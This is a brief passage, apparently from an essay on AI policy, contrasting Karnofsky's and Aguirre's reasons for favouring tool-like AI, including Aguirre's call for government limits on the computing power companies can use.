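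The reasons for recommending tools have changed too. Karnofsky thought developers would build tools anyway. Aguirre, however, expects companies to build autonomous general systems unless somebody prevents it, and he asks governments to limit the computing power companies can use.
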